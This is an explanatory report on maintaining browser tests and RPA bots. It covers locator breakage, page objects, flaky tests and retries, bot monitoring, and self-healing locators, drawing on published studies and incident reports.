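Person-hours are double the clock time because two people did the work. The XPath version took about four times as long to repair as the ID version, even though the IDs were automatically generated, a kind testers tend to distrust. The testers repaired the ID version first, so anything they learned from it would have sped up the XPath repairs and narrowed the gap. But this comparison covers only one application, one release and one pair of testers, and another tool might generate IDs that change with every release.

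The suite used 131 lines of code to find elements. In the ID version, nine of them (7%) needed changing, yet every test failed. If elements broke independently, a test that used 15 of them would have had about a one-in-three chance of passing. But the tests went through some of the same pages, so their failures were not independent. This makes the per-element estimate above uncertain and explains why the repair took so little work.

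### Page objects

The nine edits were enough because the team had used page objects. A page object is a piece of code that holds everything the tests need to know about one page, including its locators. For the checkout page used earlier, it could look like this:

```python
class CheckoutPage:
    def __init__(self, driver):
        self.driver = driver

    def place_order(self):
        self.driver.find_element(By.ID, "place-order").click()
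```

A test then calls `CheckoutPage(driver).place_order()` and contains no locator. If 20 tests place an order and the shop renames the button's ID, all 20 fail, but a developer has to correct only one line in the page object instead of one in each test.

Leotta and colleagues saw this in their timings. The first few tests in each version took much longer to repair than the later ones, because repairing them also corrected the page objects that the later ones used. The average time per test therefore depends on how many tests share a page, and a script that shares no pages with other tests would take longer to repair than the averages suggest.

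Page objects take work to build, and in this suite they made up 1,600 of the 3,320 lines of code. Christophe and colleagues found them widely used among open-source projects, and mention two, Zimbra and Mifos, whose page classes were numerous and very complex. Page objects change how many lines somebody has to edit after a test breaks, but not how often tests break.

### Figures from industry

Figures from large companies are more striking but less detailed. Christophe and colleagues cite a study that estimated that Accenture, a consulting company, spent $120 million a year stepping through broken test scripts to diagnose and repair them. They cite another in which 74% of the test scripts for Adobe's Acrobat Reader broke between two successive releases. Both studies at least partly concern desktop software and predate the current browser tools.

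Emil Alégroth, Robert Feldt and colleagues have studied the maintenance of interface tests at companies including Siemens, Saab and Spotify. These tests recognise elements by image instead of searching the DOM, so their break rates may not transfer to DOM-based tests, but the organisational problem is similar. Di Meglio and colleagues report that the work at Siemens and Saab found substantial maintenance costs and an advantage for frequent updates over rare ones. According to related work by Alégroth, cited by Zhang and colleagues, tests without frequent updates decay until the company needs a single "big-bang" effort to restore them.

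Based on their results, Zhang and colleagues recommend setting aside 15% to 20% of testing effort for maintenance, but they did not measure the hours anyone spent. In the open-source Selenium projects that Di Meglio and colleagues examined, an average of 142 commits per project touched the interface tests, against 4,339 for the application's code, or about 3% of the total. This figure is lower, but it is a share of commits rather than of testing effort. A commit can take five minutes or a week, and some of the 142 added new tests.

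A median of 104 people contributed to each project's application code, but a median of only four maintained its interface tests. Those maintainers all worked on the application too, so they were well placed to know when a page was about to change. With so few of them, losing one could hold up test maintenance.

### When automation pays for itself

Whether repair costs matter depends on what the test saves. A simple calculation compares an automated test with a person who carries out the same steps by hand. It needs six quantities:

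- *D*, the hours needed to write the automated test
- *n*, the number of runs per month
- *M*, the hours a person needs for one manual run
- *A*, the hours a person spends on one automated run, mostly reading the result
- *b*, the number of breaks per month
- *r*, the hours needed for one repair

Each month the automated test saves *n* × (*M* − *A*) hours of manual work and costs *b* × *r* hours of repair. The time until it has paid for itself is therefore:

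```
months to break even = D / (n × (M − A) − b × r)
```

A test never pays for itself if repairing it costs at least as much as it saves.

Suppose a test takes five hours to write, a manual run takes 15 minutes, and each automated run takes about a minute (0.02 hours) of somebody's time. The test breaks 0.28 times a month, and each repair takes half an hour. All these figures except the break rate are invented. Half an hour is more than Leotta and colleagues' testers needed per test, but their tests shared page objects. With weekly runs, counted as four a month, the test saves 0.92 hours a month and needs 0.14 hours of repair, so it recovers the time spent writing it after about six and a half months. With one run a month, it saves 0.23 hours and still needs 0.14 hours of repair, so recovering that time takes more than four and a half years. If each repair took an hour, the monthly test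 would take more time to repair than it saved.

In this example, how often the test runs therefore matters more than the break rate. The way the team writes the test also matters. According to Christophe and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Leotta's group found that recorded tests took less time to create than programmed ones but much more time to maintain, so recording lowers *D* and raises the repair cost. Page objects raise *D* but make repairs cheaper.

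The formula leaves out factors that can matter more than the hours. A test that runs after every change can catch a fault on the day somebody introduces it, and people would never repeat some checks by hand often enough for *M* to be meaningful. But a broken test saves nothing if nobody repairs it. One of the eight projects that Christophe and colleagues followed, a portal for sharing recordings of brain activity, made little use of its Selenium tests. Its developers deleted all of them in March 2014, saying the tests had become obsolete.

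## Flaky tests

The break-even calculation allows one minute for a person to read each result. That is enough if every failure means the application has changed or has a fault. But a flaky test passes and fails on the same version of the software, so someone has to work out whether each failure reflects a real change or fault. End-to-end tests are especially prone to flakiness because the browser, server and script run at their own speeds, and the script may reach a step before the page is ready.

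### A race between a script and a menu

The Agoda test from Zhang and colleagues, in which the script can find the second child's age in the first child's menu, shows how small the difference between a pass and a failure can be. The option for seven-year-olds has the same ID in both menus, and a failing run goes like this:

1. The script picks "5 years old" for the first child, and the page begins to close that menu.
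2. The script opens the second child's menu.
3. The script searches for "7 years old" and keeps a reference to the leftover option in the first menu.
4. The page removes the first menu.
5. The script clicks the option it found. That option no longer exists, so Selenium raises a "stale element reference" error and the test stops.

If the page removes the first menu before step 3, the script finds the right option and the test passes. The script and the page's code are the same in both runs. If the old menu stayed on the page a little longer, the click might land on it and change the first child's age to seven without causing an error at that point.

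The usual protection is an explicit wait, which keeps checking the page until some condition holds or a time limit runs out:

```python
WebDriverWait(driver, 10).until(
    EC.element_to_be_clickable((By.ID, "7-years-old"))
).click()
```

This wait gives the page up to ten seconds to produce a clickable option. Zhang and colleagues had built explicit waits into their tests, but the problem could still occur, presumably because an option left over from the first menu met the condition. Waiting for the first menu to disappear would probably help, but only somebody who knows about the leftover options would think of it.

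### Common causes

In *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (2021), Romano, Song and colleagues examined 235 flaky tests from 62 open-source web and Android projects. They searched commit messages and issue reports for words such as "flaky" and "intermittent", then read each case to find the cause and the fix.

| Cause | Web | Android | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data had not arrived or loaded | 15 | 4 | 19 |
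| Element had not finished appearing | 47 | 14 | 61 |
| Timing of an animation | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Differences between platforms or layouts | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| Problem with the testing tool's commands or element searches | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Faulty logic in the test | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| All causes | 152 | 83 | 235 |

The first three rows are all cases where a script did not wait properly. They make up 45% of the total and 52% of the web tests.

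In one web project, a test waited for a button to appear and then clicked it. The click sometimes failed because the grey shade behind a dialog box still covered the button. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in Selenium's own waiting, which mainly checks that an element is visible and enabled and can miss another element on top of it. Pop-ups cause similar trouble when they appear at a moment the script's author did not expect.

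A test for InfluxDB, a database product, created a label and then checked that the page listed it. The test failed when the server had not finished storing the label, because the list came back empty. In the charting library plotly.js, one animation moved the axes and another moved the bars. Either could start first, so the bars were sometimes in the wrong place when the test checked them. Some failures depended on the date. One calendar test was flaky only on the first two days of a month.

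In an Android browser, the testing tool's tap sometimes registered as a long press. The script had found the right element, but the tap opened a "Remove" menu instead of a website.

The evidence is mixed on whether overloaded computers cause timing problems in tests. Leinen, Perathoner and Pretschner (2024), in *On the Impact of Hitting System Resource Limits on Test Flakiness*, measured processor use during 232 interface tests for macOS, 23 of them flaky. The flaky tests spent more time at the processor's limit than the other tests, but less time there when they failed than when they passed.

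Romano and colleagues' sample covers only flaky tests that developers noticed, described as flaky and dealt with. The study left out open GitHub issues, yet among Android issues that might concern flaky interface tests, open ones outnumbered closed ones by more than 70,000 to 30,000. The table therefore probably understates how common hard-to-diagnose causes are.

### How common flaky tests are and what they cost

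Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time.

A year later, Listfield (2017) found in *Where do our flaky tests come from?* that 63,000 of Google's 4.2 million tests, less than 2%, had a flaky run in one week. This is probably lower than the earlier figure of 16% because a test that fails wrongly once every few months will seldom do so in any given week. Tests that controlled a browser through Selenium's WebDriver interface were flaky more often, at 10% for those using it from Java and 19% for those using it from Python. Listfield found that much of the difference came from the size of these tests, measured by memory use and program size, and that WebDriver itself added little.

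Before GitHub introduced a system to manage flaky tests, 1 in 11 commits had at least one failed build caused by a flaky test, according to its *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020). Okta, which sells login software, reports in *AutoGuardian* (2025) that its rota for handling failing tests took up four months of engineering time a year.

The most recent large estimate comes from Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira. In *Taming Test Flakiness*, Atlassian attributes about 15% of failures in Jira's backend repository to flaky tests and says the resulting reruns waste more than 150,000 hours of developer time a year. At 1,800 working hours a year each, that is the time of about 83 people. EuroSTAR, which runs software testing conferences, dates Atlassian's figures to December 2025. Atlassian published the estimate in a post about the tool it built to solve the problem, so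 it had some reason to choose a high one.

*Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*, by Leinen, Elsner and colleagues, gives a smaller figure but explains the method behind it. Flaky interface tests took up at least 2.5% of developer time, or about three quarters of one person's job, on a product that about 30 developers maintain at CQSE, a German software company. Developers spent 1.1% of their time investigating failures, 1.3% repairing tests and 0.1% building tools to track them. The estimate is based on working hours booked from 2018 to 2022 and six months of test logs. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the cloud software OpenStack, still cites 2.5% as the industrial estimate.

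At CQSE the median repair took 27 minutes in 2018 and 109 minutes in 2022. Developers give higher numbers from memory. In a survey for *FlakyGuard* (2025), a tool that repairs flaky tests automatically, 8 of 19 developers estimated that each repair saved them a day or more.

Old figures can also reappear as new ones. Atlassian's *Introducing Flaky Test Detection in Bitbucket Tests* attributes the 84% figure to another company's "2026 benchmarks", but Micco published the same number for Google ten years earlier.

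### Waits, retries and quarantine

The most direct response is to improve how the script waits. Of the 235 tests in Romano and colleagues' sample, developers corrected the waiting code in 43 and added or lengthened a fixed delay in 21. One of the 43 already contained a 200-millisecond wait, but the script did not pause because a keyword was missing. In another project, developers raised a delay from three seconds to ten, which made the failure rarer without removing its cause.

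Tests that wait for a page to load can miss a slowdown. If a page used to load in one second and now takes nine, a test with a ten-second limit still passes, though visitors would notice the delay. Some teams turn off animations during tests, so the tests also miss any fault that occurs only while something on the page is moving.

Retries take less work for the developer. The testing system reruns a failed test and reports a failure only if every attempt fails. SAP reruns a failed test of its HANA database three times, according to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026).

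If a test fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the share of failures that remain after *k* retries is:

```
reported failures = p^(k + 1)
```

If a check fails wrongly 2% of the time, allowing one retry reduces that to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, because both runs must fail. Retries also make real faults harder to detect. If a fault shows in only half the runs, one run detects it 50% of the time, but a run with one retry detects it only 25% of the time.

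| What makes the test fail | No retry | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| False failure in 2% of runs | 2% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| Real fault that shows in half the runs | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Real fault that shows every time | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a suite of 100 such tests, 87% of runs would contain at least one false failure without retries, compared with 4% with one retry. Leinen and colleagues calculated from the failure rates of CQSE's interface tests that false failures would have stopped 67% of pipelines (the automatic sequences that build and test each change) without retries and 3.4% with one retry.

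In practice the runs are not quite independent. If a server is slow for ten minutes, an immediate retry will probably fail too. Only 52% of CQSE's pipelines had a failure that a retry cleared, which suggests that false failures cluster. CQSE later allowed up to five retries. Over the next five months, 12% of the pipelines with a flaky failure needed more than one retry, whereas the earlier model implied 5%. The tests had changed by then, so the comparison is rough, but a test that has just failed wrongly seems more likely than usual to fail wrongly again.

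Even so, retries save CQSE a lot of work. An automatic rerun costs about 0.02 cents of computing time, while a manual investigation costs $5.67, assuming a developer's hour costs $150. Leinen and colleagues also argue that an intermittent fault usually predates the change under test, so developers can merge the change and investigate the fault later.

Flaky failures need investigation because the product sometimes causes them. Of the 197 flaky-test repairs at CQSE that made relevant changes, 25% changed the product, either alone or together with the test. Running tests more often also helps detect faults. If each run with one retry has a 25% chance of detecting a fault, ten independent runs have a 94% chance.

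Quarantine goes further and stops a flaky test from blocking anyone's work. At Google, a tool removed tests from the required set when they became too flaky and filed bug reports for the developers. Micco warned that this could easily hide a real race condition in the product. Slack's *Handling Flaky Tests at Scale* reports that automatic detection and suppression reduced test job failures from 57% to less than 5%. That rate measures how often tests interrupted developers, so suppressing a test lowers it whether or not anyone repairs the test.

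Some teams delete the test, skip it or ignore its failures. Romano and colleagues group these responses as removal, which accounts for 73 of their 235 cases. If the test was the only one for the checkout, a later change could break the checkout unnoticed. Quarantine can also lose a useful check. Leinen and colleagues cite a case study in which flaky tests were good at revealing faults that occur every time.

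### Ignored failures

Micco wrote that engineers at Google quite commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests because so many earlier failures had been false. Some dismissed a failure as flaky and only later realised that their own code had caused it. He compared this with airline pilots who ignored an alarm on Boeing 737s. He was describing what he had seen and gave no measurement. When a reader asked how many flaky failures came from real faults, he replied that Google kept no accurate count.

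The habit of assuming that test failures are false is easy to understand. CQSE's staff recorded the causes of 686 failed pipelines, and attributed 206 to flaky tests and 83 to real test failures. An engineer who assumed that every test failure was false would have been correct about 71% of the time, but would have missed all 83 real ones.

The most direct sign of harm comes from research by Rahman and Rigby, cited by Leinen and colleagues, which found that Firefox builds with failing flaky tests received more crash reports than the average build. People may have ignored useful warnings, or those builds may have been worse in other ways. CQSE's developers, however, did not regard missed bugs as a relevant problem and noticed no increase after the company allowed more retries, though they could judge only by the bugs that somebody had found. Frequent false failures probably lead engineers to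 ignore some real ones, but nobody in these studies measured how many.

A safeguard that interrupts users without cause probably has the same effect. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is harmful. The safeguard asks the user to confirm that one, but it also asks about 2% of the harmless ones because a page was slow or a pop-up covered the total. The user gets about 21 requests, 20 of them needless, and may well approve the harmful action out of habit. An engineer can rerun a test to see whether a failure was real, but the user has only the request to judge by, and can often switch the safeguard off to stop the interruptions.

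Retries could remove some of these interruptions, but it would be dangerous to accept a single pass, as is done in testing. If a spending-cap check finds no total because the page is still loading, it can wait and read again before asking the user. If it reads $62 and then $42 against a limit of $50, accepting the second reading could let through an order over the limit, so it should ask. Later runs also won't catch a mistake in time, as they might for a test, because the agent has already placed the order.

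## RPA bots in production

Retrying is riskier for an RPA bot than for a test, because a bot works on a company's real records. If a bot presses "Save" and the application freezes before confirming, a second attempt may enter the same invoice twice. Often nobody is watching the bot. In *Sustainability in Robotic Process Automation*, Daase, Pandey and colleagues distinguish attended bots, which an employee starts and monitors, from unattended bots, which run on a server on a schedule or in response to an event.

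### How a bot finds a field

The method depends on how much information the application makes available. In a web application the bot can search the DOM, as a browser test does. RPA products usually call the locator a selector. In UiPath, a selector for the invoice number field on a supplier's website could look like this:

```xml
<html app='chrome.exe' title='Supplier portal' />
<webctrl tag='INPUT' id='invoice-number' />
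```

The `html` line identifies the browser window by its program and page title, and the `webctrl` line identifies the field. The selector therefore breaks if the supplier changes the page title or the field's ID. Some titles include a date or a customer's name, so developers replace that part with an asterisk, which stands for any text. This prevents many breaks, but if two customers' records are open, the selector may match the wrong one.

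Windows provides a description of a desktop program's windows, buttons and fields, which screen readers also use. A selector can refer to the names, types and IDs of these elements. Some older programs draw their own buttons without registering them with Windows, so the description contains one large window with nothing inside it.

Remote desktops have the same problem. The application runs on another computer, which sends a picture of its screen, so the bot receives pixels instead of a tree of elements. Some RPA vendors supply a component that passes the missing information along, but somebody has to install it on the remote computer, which may belong to a client. Without it, the bot can search the picture for a stored image of the button, or use text recognition to find a label such as "Invoice number" and click a fixed distance to its right. The crudest method is to click at fixed screen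 coordinates.

Bots that click at fixed screen coordinates break easily. Suppose a developer records a click on "Approve" at a point 800 pixels from the left and 400 from the top. If the bot later runs on a computer that enlarges everything to 125%, the button moves to about (1000, 500). The bot still clicks at (800, 400), which now shows whatever used to be at (640, 320). An unattended bot can have this problem on its first day, because the server it runs on may use a different screen resolution from the developer's laptop.

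| Method | What breaks it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | Renamed ID or window title, rebuilt page | Usually no match |
| Stored image | New icon, colour scheme or resolution | No match, or a wrong match with a similar button |
| Text recognition | New wording, small or blurred text | No match, or a misread value |
| Screen coordinates | Moved window, new resolution or layout | Wrong match |
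| Keyboard shortcut | New shortcut, or a pop-up in front of the window | Keystrokes go to the wrong place |

In The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break*, Stephan Blasilli, who leads business transformation at a renewable energy company, recommends that bots search for a field's label or use keyboard shortcuts, because techniques that map the screen layout fail when the layout changes. Mapping the layout is the easiest technique for staff without technical training, so many bots probably start that way. According to the article, labels can also change in the next release.

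### Software that belongs to somebody else

A bot's developer can seldom ask the application's owner not to change a button. RPA works without changes to the application, so nobody has to involve the owner, who may not know that a bot depends on the screen. Wewerka and Reichert (2020), in *Robotic Process Automation - A Systematic Literature Review and Assessment Framework*, reviewed 63 publications, 15 of them case studies. Outsourcing companies, which do office work for other firms, were the subject of three case studies, more than any other kind of business. Their bots may have to work in clients' systems as well as their own.

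Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel interviewed six consultants in 2021 about problems with implementing RPA for *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation implementation* (2024). One said that developers have to correct the bot's code whenever a user interface changes. Another reported that small changes to the HTML of an outside website can impair a bot. The same consultant warned that changes in source data may require constant adjustments, which take so much time that they "can ruin the business case".

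A change in the data can also make a bot do the wrong thing without raising an error. If a supplier starts writing dates with the day first, a bot that expects the month first will read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. It will stop only when it reaches a date such as 25/04, because there is no month 25.

Login changes tend to stop a bot completely. A company may add a second login step that sends a code to a phone, and a bot cannot receive the code unless somebody arranges a substitute for the phone. A password may also expire, or an administrator may withdraw a permission the bot needs. Daase and colleagues warn that as companies add bots, several may depend on the same system, so one such change can stop them all.

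They overstate the risk when they write that a bot fails as soon as the interface of any application it uses changes, because a selector that relies on an ID can survive a new layout. But the risk grows with the number of applications a bot uses. If each of four applications has an independent 5% chance of breaking the bot in a given month, the bot has about a 19% chance of breaking that month.

### How often bots break

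The most specific figures come from a May 2022 survey for Robocorp, which sold open-source RPA tools in competition with the established products. According to IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users*, 69% of respondents had broken bots at least once a week, and 41% said a repair took more than five hours. Robocorp had an interest in showing that existing bots were unreliable, and IDM gives no sample size.

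Part of the survey's analysis openly favours Robocorp's product. When asked about the main value of RPA, 34% of respondents chose its ability to adapt current technology and 22% its ability to scale. The survey's conclusion that 56% would benefit from open-source RPA comes from adding these two figures, though neither answer mentions open source.

The 69% also counts respondents, so it doesn't show how often a single bot breaks. For example, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the federal government, had 119 active bots in December 2022, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). If one bot a week broke in a group that size, each bot would break about once every 2.3 years on average. On a team with five bots, one break a week would mean each bot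 broke about every five weeks, but both teams would give the same answer to Robocorp's question.

The repair times are also hard to interpret. In finance, 48% of respondents said that a fix took 24 hours or more, while only 41% of all respondents needed over five hours. Both figures can be true only if repairs are much faster in some other industries. It is also unclear whether the hours are working time or include waiting. If they include waiting, a ten-minute fix that needs a manager's approval could count as a day.

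Academic work is more careful but gives little evidence of how often bots break. Kraus and colleagues and Daase and colleagues explain why bots break and how firms respond, but the first study interviewed six people and the second three experts, too few to establish a rate. For *The Rise of Robotic Process Automation in Chile*, Ríos, Peña and Agnese (2025) surveyed 103 professionals in the second half of 2023. Forty chose robot maintenance as a future challenge, the same number as chose long-term unemployment, and only five chose the risk that robots can make mistakes faster. But 68 said their companies had not started using RPA, so the answers mostly show what people expected.

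Papers on RPA also repeat a claim that around half of all RPA projects fail. Kraus et al. and Ríos et al. both cite it from Herm et al., who developed a framework for running such projects, so the two citations aren't independent evidence. Neither of the two papers explains how the failures were counted. A project can also fail before its bot runs, so even an accurate failure rate would be weak evidence of how often bots break.

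Organisations' own reports can be unreliable too. The US housing department, HUD, reported that 14 bots were saving 13,644 hours of work a year as of March 2022, but its inspector general found seven bots in use, saving 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023). GSA's inspector general also doubted that agency's claim of more than 240,000 hours a year, because the agency had not checked the savings with the people who used the bots. An organisation that doesn't know how many of its bots are in use is unlikely to have more reliable figures on how often they break.

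### Who looks after the bots

Many firms put a central team, often called a centre of excellence, in charge of their bots. An RPA consultant in France, interviewed by Daase and colleagues, described how such a team handles a fault. A user who notices that the bot is not working properly opens a ticket, unless the problem lies in the business data. The team reads the bot's logs and, if the interface has changed, corrects the code in a separate validation environment, then updates the documentation. Another expert recommended separating the developers who repair bots from the controllers who schedule, start and stop them.

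This routine starts when a user notices a problem, so it suits bots whose results somebody looks at every day. Other bots have to report trouble themselves, commonly through an exception queue. When the bot can't complete a case, it puts the case in the queue with a reason and goes on to the next. An employee then handles the queued cases by hand. Wewerka and Reichert note that, of the RPA definitions they collected, only the IEEE Standards Association's mentions people handling exceptions.

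The reasons in the queue help staff tell supplier mistakes from interface changes. If three of 200 invoices lack an order number, the suppliers probably left it out. If all 200 fail because the bot can't find the "Approve" button, the screen has probably changed, and someone should stop the bot and call a developer. The queue doesn't help with a wrong match, because the bot treats the case as complete.

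Firms also need a way to continue the work while a bot is broken. Daase and colleagues recommend always having an emergency staff member available to take over. That person has to know the task, which may become less likely the longer a bot has done it. Two consultants in Kraus and colleagues' study said that employees often had little understanding of the processes they carried out even before automation. The Enterprisers Project mentions support contracts with different response times, so that a firm can pay for a quick repair of an important bot and wait until Monday for a minor one.

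The City of Sendai's RPA maintenance contract in Japan covers repairs needed because of changes to the city's systems. If a repair takes more than a minor correction to a bot's script, the contractor may count the work towards the number of tasks it has agreed to deliver. The contractor must also keep the logs for five years. In the United States, *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), a report by the tax service's inspector general (TIGTA), recommended allocating direct and indirect costs to each bot to show its true cost.

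The simplest protection is advance notice of a change, so that developers can test the bot on the new version first. Notice is easiest to arrange when the firm controls the application, but the people who run it still have to know about the bot. The GSA audit reviewed the security plans of 16 systems that bots used and found that seven plans did not mention bots. An administrator who checked one of those seven before an update would not have learned that there were bot developers to warn.

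GSA required automatic alerts if a bot read or moved more data than it should, weekly reviews of each bot's logs, and an annual review of each bot. The auditors found that the agency had never built the alerts and had not carried out the annual reviews, and that the employees responsible for the weekly reviews had never received access to the logs. Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 the agency published a new policy that dropped all three monitoring requirements.

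The inspector general warned that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before GSA noticed. FedScoop reports that the agency disputed this. The audit doesn't describe any bot doing this, but without the log reviews GSA had one less way to detect it.

### What case times can reveal

Unusual run times may reveal errors that a bot can't report. A bot follows fixed instructions, so similar cases should take similar times. If a bot that usually needs three minutes finishes a case in eight seconds, it has probably skipped most of the work. If cases suddenly take six minutes, it may be waiting for an element that no longer appears.

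Manufacturers use statistical process control to spot such irregularities. They calculate the average and usual spread of a measurement while production is running well, and investigate when new measurements fall outside set limits. Průcha adapted this method to RPA in *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023). Office processes rarely have agreed limits, so he compared measures of spread that don't need them across 12 bots, ten from banks and two from human resources departments.

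The measure that worked best was the coefficient of mean deviation. It is the average distance of the case times from their mean, divided by the mean:

```
CMD = (1/n) × Σ |xᵢ − μ| / μ
```

Here *n* is the number of cases, *xᵢ* is the time for one case and *μ* is the mean time. Dividing by the mean makes slow and fast bots comparable. Průcha gives five sample times for one bot: 213, 215, 210, 214 and 211 seconds. Their mean is 212.6 seconds and their average distance from it is 1.68 seconds, so the CMD is 0.008. His times for another bot, which include outliers he added for illustration, are 208, 199, 203, 496 and 488 seconds, and their CMD is 0.43.

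The table shows the results for all cases, sorted by success rate, the share of cases that the bot processed successfully.

| Bot | Cases | Success rate | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFP | 400 | 100% | 0.24 |
| P9 | 310 | 99% | 0.06 |
| P10 | 90 | 99% | 0.11 |
| P1 | 440 | 96% | 0.12 |
| P8 | 1,650 | 94% | 0.20 |
| P2 | 150 | 93% | 0.26 |
| P3 | 450 | 91% | 0.36 |
| P6 | 380 | 82% | 0.21 |
| P5 | 420 | 69% | 0.34 |
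| P7 | 90 | 57% | 0.50 |
| P4 | 90 | 19% | 0.51 |
| MP | 1,000 | 5% | 0.90 |

Bots with more irregular times succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.91. Much of this correlation comes from the four worst bots, and a bot that fails most of its cases is easy to spot without statistics. Among the seven bots with success rates above 90%, the correlation falls to about −0.70. The EFP bot never failed, but its times varied more than those of five bots that sometimes did. A single threshold for variation across all bots would therefore produce false alarms, and comparing each bot with its own past is probably safer. Průcha did not test this, because he compared different bots rather than following one through a change.

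The number of unusually long or short cases (outliers) did not predict the success rate. A few cases may be slow just because the server was busy. Průcha therefore prefers the CMD, which gives extreme values less weight than the standard deviation does.

Timing can't reveal every error. In the AddressBook example from the browser tests, the script typed a company's name into the nickname field, which takes as long as typing it into the right one. A success rate also misses such errors if the bot counts every case it finishes as successful. To catch them, somebody has to check the records, for example by comparing the invoice total in the accounting system with the total on the original documents.

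### Bots that kept running

A health service trust that runs two hospitals in and near east London used an RPA bot to transfer patients between national waiting lists and its own, the Barking and Dagenham Post reported. According to internal reports released under freedom of information law, an automated process deleted patients after 180 days if the trust had no capacity to offer them an appointment. It removed 1,800 patients without informing their family doctors, and the trust did not know. The error came to light in May, and minutes from the group that investigated it show that the trust had no "head of RPA" in charge of monitoring the bot.

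The newspaper blames the RPA programme, but the 180-day rule seems to have caused the deletions, rather than a changed screen. An Australian case shows more clearly what happens when a system isn't updated after its surroundings change. A 2022 law change gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports the Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that nobody had updated the mostly automated system to include this decision. The system kept freezing payments incorrectly for more than two years. It was probably not an RPA bot, and the law had changed rather than an interface, but the system still appeared to work.

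Neither case shows a bot entering wrong data because of a page redesign. Public accounts of such errors seem scarce, perhaps because companies that find them in their own records have little reason to publish them. The best evidence of how often a changed page leads to a wrong match therefore comes from browser tests, where Stocco and colleagues put wrong matches at 4% or 5% of locator breakages.

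A bot's speed makes its errors more damaging. In Global Government Forum's *Take out the tedious*, a speaker named Laakso describes a common worry about RPA, that a person's bad day leaves 200 cases to correct while a robot's leaves 20,000. If nobody notices for a working week, the robot leaves 100,000. A daily check limits the damage by shortening the time an error can last, even if it can't prevent the error. At the hospitals, a daily count of patients leaving the list without an appointment might have exposed the problem long before it reached 1,800.

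## Self-healing locators and automated repair

Much of the work of repairing tests and bots is finding the same button again after its ID or place in the DOM has changed. Researchers have tried to automate this for more than a decade. Some tools write locators that are less likely to break. Others provide self-healing locators, which look for a replacement when a locator fails so that the script can continue. A correct replacement saves a manual repair, but a wrong one makes the script click or read the wrong element when it would otherwise have stopped with an error.

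### Locators that last longer

Robula+ is an algorithm from Leotta's group that writes XPath locators. It starts with an expression that matches everything and narrows it until only the intended element is left. On the earlier checkout page with two buttons, the search could go like this:

1. `//*` matches all seven elements on the page.
2. `//button` matches the two buttons.
3. `//button[@name="order"]` matches only "Place order", so the search ends.

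Robula+ often has several attributes to choose from. It prioritizes those that its designers expect to survive a change and ignores some that they consider too fragile. It can also use the element's text. The resulting locators are short, so few changes can affect them, but they can become ambiguous. In one example, Robula+ generates `//td/*/div`, which finds a `div` two levels below a table cell. If a developer adds another `div` two levels below any table cell, the locator matches both.

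Leotta and colleagues tested Robula+ on 675 elements from six open-source web applications. They used it to create a locator for each element in one release, then checked whether the locator still found the same element in a release eight months to almost five years later. Overall, 12% of the locators broke, ranging from 2% for Collabtive to 33% for PPMA.

### Several locators and a vote

Leotta and colleagues noticed that locators written by different methods tend to break on different changes. Their multi-locator therefore keeps five locators for each element and lets them vote:

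1. Each locator searches the new page. A locator that finds nothing, or more than one element, loses its vote.
2. Each remaining locator votes for the element it finds, with a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how reliable that kind of locator is.
3. The element with the highest total wins.
4. The tool rewrites every locator that doesn't find the winner, so that all five agree again before the next release.

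The total for an element combines the weights of the locators that chose it:

```
vote = 1 − (1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × ...
```

The locators' weights can determine which element is selected. In the earlier table of personal details, three of the five locators find "Male" after the gender row is added, and the other two still find the phone number. If every locator has a weight of 0.5, "Male" scores 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 and the phone number scores 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the wrong element is selected.

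Leotta and colleagues then give the absolute XPath a weight of 0.25, the XPath that starts from an ID a weight of 0.5, and each of the three locators from more careful algorithms a weight of 0.9. One of those three is among the locators that find "Male".

```
"Male":        1 − 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.9625
phone number:  1 − 0.1 × 0.1        = 0.99
```

Now the phone number narrowly wins the vote. Leotta and colleagues interpret each total as the probability that the vote is correct, but two elements can't each have a probability above 96% of being the right one. The formula also treats the locators' mistakes as independent. Here three locators fail because of the same extra row, and the formula counts them as three separate pieces of evidence.

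For the main experiment, they set each application's weights according to how well each kind of locator had held up in the other five. The table shows how many of the 675 elements each method lost.

| Method | Elements lost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute XPath | 449 | 67% |
| XPath starting from an ID where possible | 331 | 49% |
| Algorithm by Montoto and colleagues | 151 | 22% |
| Selenium IDE's XPath | 107 | 16% |
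| Robula+ | 78 | 12% |
| Vote with equal weights | 59 to 68 | 9% to 10% |
| Vote with learned weights | 55 | 8% |
| Best result any vote could reach | 46 | 7% |

Equal-weight voting has a range because ties can go either way. The last row counts an element as lost only if none of the five locators found it. Weighted voting came close to that limit, so most of its remaining losses were elements that no locator found.

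Leotta and colleagues report outcomes for individual locators, with five locators per element. Converted to elements, their figures show that the vote found nothing for 30 of the 55 lost elements and picked the wrong element for the other 25. The vote therefore returned an answer for 645 elements, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong.

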